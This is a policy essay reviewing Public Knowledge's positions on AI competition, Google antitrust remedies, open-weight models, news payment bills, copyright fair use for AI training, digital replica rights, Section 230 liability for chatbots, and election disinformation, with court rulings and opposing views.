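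Others think the order was about right. Techdirt's *Judge Mehta’s Google Antitrust Remedies* supports the refusal to break up Google, because Google's illegal conduct was in its contracts, and points out that a payment ban could save Google billions while killing Firefox. It says the data sharing should do more, since a newcomer cannot reproduce decades of crawling. Natalia Kapani Ten Eyck, in *Did the DOJ already destroy Google’s AI Advantage?*, goes further, arguing that Google must now hand over the data it built its AI business on. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that AI is already doing what the government wanted a breakup to do. Searches in Apple's Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, which an Apple executive attributed to AI apps.

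Mehta's own findings give some reason to doubt this, because improving Bing was not enough without access to users. Microsoft added AI to Bing and believed it had closed the gap in quality, at least on desktop computers, yet no new distributor chose Bing and its market share did not rise. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, also argues that AI may strengthen Google, because Google can show its own AI answers to people who already use its search engine.

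Google has caught up in quality. OpenAI's chief executive declared a "code red" in late November 2025 after Google released Gemini 3, according to an article in ProMarket by Ramzanali and Thayer. They attribute Google's strength to the money, computing power and data it gained from its illegal monopoly. But the episode also shows two companies competing hard, and nobody knows how far Google would have got with lawful profits alone. The case for stopping the payments is stronger than the case for selling Chrome, because the court found that the payments caused the harm.

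The government now seems to agree. Google has appealed both the finding and the remedies, and the Justice Department and the states have appealed for tougher remedies. In July 2026 they asked the D.C. Circuit to ban the payments but did not seek the sale of Chrome, according to Drecksler (2026), in *Public Knowledge asks the appeals court to force a Chrome divestiture*. A few days later, Public Knowledge asked for both the ban and the sale. It argued that an independent Chrome would make its own decisions about privacy and how to add AI to the browser. In a brief earlier in the year, when Google wanted the pause, the group had written that the court "got it right". A weak order is still better than none, but the group judged the order more favorably when the question was whether to pause it than when the question was whether to strengthen it.

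The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports free enterprise, told the appeals court that the order already goes too far. WLF (2026) objects that the order forces Google to deal with competitors and covers AI markets that were not at issue in the trial. The second objection is serious because the 2024 finding concerned only search and search advertising. Mehta answered that a remedy may stop a monopolist from repeating the same conduct with its next product. Tech Policy Press expected oral argument in late 2026 or early 2027.

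Because lawsuits are slow, Public Knowledge also wants Congress to set rules for the largest platforms. It supports the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which senators reintroduced in June 2026. Macpherson (2026) writes in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too* that the bill would stop dominant platforms from favouring their own products and require them to work with other services. This matters for AI because, as Garcia and his colleagues explained in 2023, if people ask a chatbot what to buy, its owner could steer them towards its own goods or those of its partners.

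### Public AI and open-weight models

Besides rules like these, which limit what dominant companies can do, Public Knowledge would create alternatives to those companies. The 2023 comments propose a "public option", a large AI model that anyone may use, paid for and run by a body answerable to the public. The government could build it with public computing power and data, starting from the National AI Research Resource, a federal program to give researchers both. The model would compete with private ones and let outsiders study choices that companies now make in private, such as which political topics a chatbot avoids.

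The idea reached a wider audience with the 2024 white paper *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good*. Garcia was one of several authors, but the paper came from the Public AI Network, a coalition of researchers and advocates, rather than from Public Knowledge itself. It blames the growing concentration of power partly on the high costs of computing, data and compliance. The point about compliance is awkward for Public Knowledge, because a new regulator would add to those costs, which large companies can bear more easily. Public AI also carries a risk of political control. A government that tells private companies what counts as truthful output could do the same to a model it owns, unless the law gave the body running it real independence.

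Open-weight models need no public budget. Developers use most of the computing power in the first stage of training, when a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of data. A start-up that begins with someone else's finished model can skip that stage and needs far less computing power from a cloud company. Garcia made this argument in July 2023, when he and his colleagues could point to only one such model. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, found that many developers were using open models and that barriers to entry were falling.

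CERRE also warned that some developers were becoming dependent on a few large models. A start-up that builds on a free model depends on the model's maker to release the next one, and must still rent computers to run it. Open weights make it cheaper to build products on AI, but they do much less to help anyone compete to make the most capable models.

The main objection to open weights is that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and misuse it, for example to plan a cyberattack. In March 2024 Public Knowledge filed comments with the NTIA, which was studying whether the government should restrict open weights. That year the group answered such fears by pointing to how much open research had revealed about AI's risks. In July the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should watch for signs of greater danger.

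Public Knowledge's answer was reasonable for the models of 2024 but is weaker for much more capable ones, because finding a dangerous ability does not help if thousands of people already have the model. The group does not seem to have said since whether any level of capability would change its mind. It could accept a limit and keep its argument about competition, since most start-ups do not need the most powerful model.

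### Who should pay for news?

Publishers also complain of Google's power, but Public Knowledge opposes the remedy many of them want, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (JCPA). The bill would let news publishers and broadcasters bargain jointly with the largest platforms over payment for their content, which antitrust law might otherwise treat as price-fixing. If talks failed, arbitrators could set the price. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved versions in 2022 and 2023, but Congress has not passed the bill.

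Public Knowledge has three main objections to the JCPA. A right to payment for links and headlines would give publishers control over material that copyright leaves free to use. Large chains and broadcasters would take much of the money. The bill also forbids platforms to retaliate against publishers, which could force them to carry material they would otherwise reject. The group once proposed a savings clause, which limits a bill's effect on other law. By 2026, however, it was asking supporters to tell Congress that the JCPA would "hurt the news that matters most".

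Publishers reply that a local paper has no hope of bargaining alone with Google. They add that the bill leaves copyright law unchanged, excludes the largest national newspapers and ties much of the money to spending on journalists. Experience abroad supports both sides. Australian publishers obtained deals reportedly worth about A$200 million a year after a similar law passed in 2021. In Canada, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. But Meta avoided payment by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in 2023, and small outlets lost many of their readers as a result.

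AI summaries have made the publishers' case stronger. Platforms used to argue that links helped publishers by sending readers to their sites, where they saw advertisements or subscribed. A summary often gives readers what they wanted without a visit. Public Knowledge argued in a January 2024 post that the JCPA would not save local news from AI either. The bill's design partly supports this view. It covers only the very largest platforms, so an AI company without a search engine or social network might owe nothing.

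Publishers have so far done badly in court. When Mehta set the search remedies, he refused to make Google give them more control over how its AI uses their pages. In 2026 he also dismissed three antitrust suits over AI training and AI answers, brought by two newspaper publishers, the education company Chegg and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*. Singh (2026), in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, argues that he rejected only the plaintiffs' particular theories. She wants the government to bring a new case based on monopsony, the power of a dominant buyer to force down what it pays. Such a case would address the publishers' weak position without creating a new right over links, so it might suit Public Knowledge better than the JCPA.

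For local news, Public Knowledge would start with the advertising market. In April 2025 a second judge, Leonie Brinkema, found that Google held an illegal monopoly in the technology that sells advertising space on websites. Google runs both the software publishers use to offer their space and the exchange where advertisers bid for it. Macpherson explains that advertisers paid more as a result, and publishers had to build higher paywalls to survive. In September 2026 Brinkema declined to break up the business but ordered changes to how it operates. For example, Google may no longer require publishers that use its software to use its exchange too, according to Gallaher (2026) in *Google Ad Tech Remedies Show Need for Legislation*.

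Public Knowledge therefore supports the AMERICA Act, a bipartisan bill that would stop a dominant company from owning both sides of this business. Publishers could then keep more of what advertisers pay, and nobody would have to pay for a link. Macpherson also proposed in 2020 that platforms finance a fact-checking fund, which would bring some money to newsrooms. But a fairer advertising market helps a newspaper only when people visit its pages, and AI summaries are reducing those visits.

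## What does it say about training data, likenesses and AI output?

Public Knowledge believes that copyright law already lets developers train AI on other people's work, and that Congress should not change that law. But it supports a new right for people whose voice or face AI imitates, and it thinks AI companies should be liable for what their chatbots write. Garcia and Meredith Rose set out the copyright position in October 2023 comments to the Copyright Office, which was studying whether AI required new laws.

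### The argument for lawful training

American courts decide whether unlicensed copying is fair use by weighing four factors, none of which is decisive alone. Reed Smith's *When standards become law fair use kicks in* summarises them as the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The first factor favours "transformative" uses, which put the work to a new purpose.

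Garcia and Rose first split AI development into three stages, often carried out by different organisations. Somebody assembles a dataset, a developer trains a model on it, and a company puts the model into a product. Most of the copying happens at the first stage, though sometimes there is very little. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so the training software makes the same temporary copies as a browser.

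For datasets that do contain copies, the comments rely on two precedents. Google scanned millions of whole books without permission to make them searchable, and the courts found this fair because readers saw only snippets, which did not replace the books. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a games company copied Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The court allowed the copying because it was a step towards new games. Garcia and Rose see a training dataset as the same kind of step, since nobody downloads one to read the books in it. They add that the case law protects copying for the purpose of learning even when the final product competes directly with the copyright owner's.

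They argue that the second stage, training, needs no fair use defence. They compare it to reading a book, which copyright has never let an author forbid. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that they capture general patterns, and copyright protects an author's expression but not ideas or patterns. They say the finished model does not contain the works, citing the image generator Stable Diffusion, which takes up 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training collection takes up around 80,000 gigabytes.

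The model cannot hold all those pictures, but it can hold some. In January 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got Stable Diffusion to reproduce about a hundred of its training images almost exactly, mostly ones that appeared many times in the data. Garcia and Rose accept that some outputs can break the law. They write that an "ideal" model would not reliably reproduce anything, and that design flaws may cause infringement. It is still disputed whether such a model is itself a copy. In November 2025 a London court decided that Stable Diffusion was not a copy, and a week later a Munich court decided that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics.

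The comments do not address the use of pirated sources, which later became an important issue in court. They describe datasets as generally based on publicly accessible information, although *The Atlantic* had reported two months earlier that Meta and others had trained models on a large collection of pirated books.

### Why not give artists more copyright?

Garcia and Rose accept that AI threatens creative work, citing game artwork and book covers as work that companies were already handing to software. They doubt that copyright can help, because most artists sell to a few large companies that can dictate terms. An author who gained a right to license work for AI training would probably have to sign it over to a publisher. They instead recommend competition policy, labour law, a stronger safety net and unions, with the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike as the model. But unions would not help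 all artists in this way because, as they note, novelists and musicians usually count as independent contractors and cannot bargain collectively as screenwriters do.

In the comments, Public Knowledge also opposes requiring developers to get consent first, because the number of works makes this impractical. It says companies should voluntarily let creators opt out, under a system separate from copyright. Damages for infringement can reach $150,000 per work, so under copyright a developer who overlooked a few opt-outs might face ruin, and would in effect have to license everything. Public Knowledge would rather require developers to publish their full training data, or summaries where the data are private, so that artists could at least find out who had used their work.

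### The rights holders' reply

Publishers, record labels and authors mostly object that AI damages the market for the originals. In an October brief against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that a market in training licences already exists, so unlicensed training costs owners money. It cites OpenAI's agreement with the Associated Press and Amazon's with *The New York Times*. The argument is partly circular, because owners lose a fee only if the law entitles them to one. But the agreements undermine the claim that licensing is impractical, at least for large collections with a single owner.

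A broader version of the objection is "market dilution". A model trained on romance novels can produce thousands more, which may take sales from the novelists even if no sentence is copied. Garcia and Rose deny that AI models replace the works they learn from. Yet in the same comments they warn that AI lets big entertainment companies "flood an already-crowded market with low-cost alternatives". They could reply that fair use concerns substitutes for a particular work and that competition from new works is lawful. That is a respectable reading of the law, but they would still be conceding the economic harm.

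The Copyright Alliance also relies on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, in which the Supreme Court held that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original needs some further justification, even if it adds something new. The Court decided the case five months before Public Knowledge's comments, which do not mention it.

### What the courts have decided

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative AI in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training Anthropic's models was highly transformative. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well, which is very close to Public Knowledge's comparison with reading. But he found that Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, whatever the company later did with them. Anthropic settled with authors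 and publishers for $1.5 billion, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer and found the training highly transformative. But he rejected the schoolchildren comparison because no child can produce endless competing books. He thought market dilution would often defeat a fair use defence, but found that the thirteen authors suing Meta had offered no meaningful evidence of it. Contreras (2026) summarises the ruling as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to the authors' poor lawyering. In June 2026 the authors asked for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

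Both rulings support Public Knowledge's first premise, that training serves a new purpose. Law professor Edward Lee (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the judges were right about this. *Training on Trial* (Bruni, 2026) traces the judges' disagreement to pirated copies and market harm, the two subjects that the group's comments cover least.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer, though the AI in that case was not generative. Ross Intelligence built a search engine for lawyers that answered questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, using thousands of headnotes, or short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, from Thomson Reuters' legal research service, Westlaw. Ross advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

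Public Knowledge and several library groups joined an EFF-led brief supporting Ross. According to EFF, they argued that headnotes only restate what judges wrote and so deserve no copyright. A ban on using headnotes would defeat copyright's aim of "promoting the creation of useful works for the public's benefit", according to a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Tech Groups Side Against Thomson Reuters In AI Copyright Battle*. Ross pointed the court to a Justice Department statement on AI. Thomson Reuters replied in September 2026 that the statement did not support a fair use defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

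Ross lost *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* on 29 September. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that copyright covered 2,243 headnotes and that Ross had used them to build a direct competitor "for a highly similar purpose". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help people find law.

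The court also distinguished both of Public Knowledge's main precedents. Google Books had a different purpose from the books and could send readers to buy them. Accolade had to copy Sega's code to reach the parts that copyright does not protect, whereas Ross had some ten million free court opinions and used the headnotes because they were easier. The ruling contradicts the group's claim that copying to learn is lawful even for a direct competitor. It weakens the rest of the argument less, because Ross's system did not write anything new and a chatbot developer can argue that no free collection could replace modern books and journalism.

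Opinion on the ruling is predictably divided. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, argues that its fair use analysis should worry defendants in generative AI cases. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance argues that the judges misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect words when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

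In a May 2025 report, the Copyright Office had taken a middle position, concluding that some training is fair use and some is not. It accepted lost licences and market dilution as possible harms. It also rejected the comparison with human learning, since a person who learns from a book does not keep a perfect copy or work at a machine's speed. But it agreed to the group's main request by concluding that new legislation would be premature.

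More rulings are coming. OpenAI has asked a New York judge to decide fair use without a trial in the suits brought by newspapers and authors. In California, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing on 30 October 2026, the judge called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the outputs, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

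Public Knowledge supports leaving the matter to the courts because copyright has "a really strong framework" for protecting artists, Chris Lewis said in early 2026 in remarks reposted by Currier. The White House took a similar view that March. In its legislative framework, it said that training does not inherently break copyright law but recognised that courts are deciding case by case, according to CCIA's *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations for Global AI Leadership* (2026). Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a draft bill stating that unauthorised training is never fair use, as Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from March 2026* (2026) reports.

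### Can anyone own what AI makes?

Public Knowledge agrees that copyright requires a human author. The D.C. Circuit applied that rule in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had named his software as the only author of a picture, and the court held that the Copyright Act does not allow this. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

*Thaler* was an easy case because Thaler claimed no human authorship. Garcia and Rose are more interested in mixed cases, such as a song with human lyrics and an AI melody. They suggest that applicants might have to document their creative process, which some drawing software already records. They also want Congress to explore a weaker right for works made with AI, lasting perhaps five or ten years, with cheap registration and limited damages. The Copyright Office decided in January 2025 that nobody had made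 the case for such a right. The right could also work against the group's aims by giving new rights to companies that flood the market with cheap AI content.

### Voices and faces

The group favours new legislation on digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. Copyright does not cover a voice. State "right of publicity" laws often do, but they vary widely and generally protect only people whose likeness has commercial value. Garcia and Rose therefore "broadly support" a federal right for everyone. They are concerned both about singers whose voices others imitate for profit and about members of the public who are deceived by fakes. They would not protect an artist's style, because artists have always imitated one another.

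Their support depends on whether a person can transfer the right, how long it lasts, and what liability platforms face when people post replicas. They also think nobody should be liable for a "digital doppelganger", an AI-generated face or voice that happens to resemble a stranger.

The NO FAKES Act, which senators first released as a draft that same month, raises each of these issues. The version introduced in April 2025 would create a federal property right in one's own voice and likeness. A living person could not sell this right but could license it for up to ten years at a time. A young singer therefore could not sign away her voice for life, though a record label could still make a ten-year licence a condition of a contract. After death the right would pass to heirs, who could sell it, and it could last for up to 70 years. Garcia and Rose had complained that labels treat "new" music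 by dead artists as a safe bet, and a transferable right would let labels buy the rights to those artists' voices.

The bill largely solves the doppelganger problem, because it makes people liable only if they know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that they are dealing with an unauthorised replica. Its takedown duties are harder to reconcile with the group's concerns. A platform that receives a complaint must remove the replica as soon as is practical and remove matching copies too. The bill exempts parody, news and commentary, but matching software cannot recognise parody, and the risk of damages gives platforms a strong reason to remove material before checking whether it is exempt.

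Supporters of the NO FAKES Act include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the record industry, YouTube and OpenAI. They argue that a fake can spread across the country in hours, so a victim needs one national rule and a quick way to get the fake removed without suing an anonymous uploader. That is a good argument for some kind of takedown rule. Congress has accepted it for intimate images, including AI fakes, and a 2025 law requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Congress had not passed the NO FAKES Act by early 2026.

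### Who answers for a chatbot's words?

The group's best-known claim about AI output is the title of its March 2023 article, "Sorry Sydney: Generative AI Doesn't (and Shouldn't) Have a Liability Shield". Sydney was Microsoft's internal name for its Bing chatbot, and the shield is Section 230, which covers only information "provided by another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

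If a blog falsely states that a restaurant owner went to prison for fraud, and a search engine shows that sentence in its results, the owner can sue the blogger but not the search company, which is only passing on the blogger's words. If a chatbot makes the same false claim without a source, no other person supplied the words. The company that built the chatbot then seems at least partly responsible for them, and Section 230 would not protect it. The owner would still have to prove the usual elements of defamation, including that the company was at fault.

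A chatbot that finds the blog and paraphrases it falls between these cases, because the blogger made the accusation but the chatbot produced the wording. Courts have usually asked whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. A faithful paraphrase might not meet that test, but a summary that reported an arrest as a conviction would.

Jess Miers, a lawyer who specialises in internet law, argued the opposite in Techdirt the same month. She said that a chatbot produces nothing until a user prompts it and draws everything from other people's text, which makes it more like a search engine's snippets or autocomplete. She feared that without protection only the richest companies could afford to offer such tools. Her concern about cost is serious, but her legal argument is weaker. A prompt such as "who is this man?" does not supply the false claim that he was convicted,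 and the statute covers anyone who creates information even in part. Justice Neil Gorsuch seemed to share Public Knowledge's view when he said at a Supreme Court hearing, two weeks before its article appeared, that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond choosing among other people's content.

No appeals court seems to have decided the question. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT invented a lawsuit accusing him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without relying on Section 230. It found that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it, that OpenAI had warned users about errors, and that the host had suffered no damage. The case suggests that ordinary defamation law already protects AI companies more than Miers feared.

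### Disinformation and elections

In an August 2023 article on false information, Lisa Macpherson argued that generative AI "automates" disinformation, mainly by making it cheaper to produce. A propagandist who once needed writers to produce a thousand different messages now needs only a prompt. Garcia and Rose gave an example from Public Knowledge's own field. In 2017 somebody flooded the FCC with fake comments against net neutrality, up to 9.5 million of them using stolen identities. Investigators could spot the fraud because the methods were crude, but AI could have made every comment different.

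Macpherson's remedies mostly concern the platforms that spread false information. They include the digital regulator and the fact-checking fund she proposed in 2020. The 2023 comments add the federal right over one's likeness. A candidate could use it against a deepfake (a realistic fake recording or image), but it would help only after the fake had appeared, and perhaps after the vote.

Her second article, published in March 2024 when alarm was at its height, was about that year's elections. The World Economic Forum had just ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. In January, a political consultant had used an imitation of President Biden's voice in calls discouraging New Hampshire voters from voting in the primary. Within weeks, the FCC declared that existing robocall law covered AI voices, and it later fined the consultant $6 million.

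Deceptive deepfakes were far less common around the year's major elections than many people expected. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified in that period. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Half were not meant to deceive, and most of the others would have been cheap to make without AI. They concluded that the demand for false stories matters more than the supply. This supports Macpherson's focus on platforms and newsrooms, but not the idea that automation would transform elections.

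These counts are less informative about the danger in the FCC example, because researchers can collect famous fake videos but may never notice ten thousand ordinary-looking comments, each written by a machine in a different voice. AI has also improved a great deal since 2024, so a quiet election that year is weak evidence about later ones.
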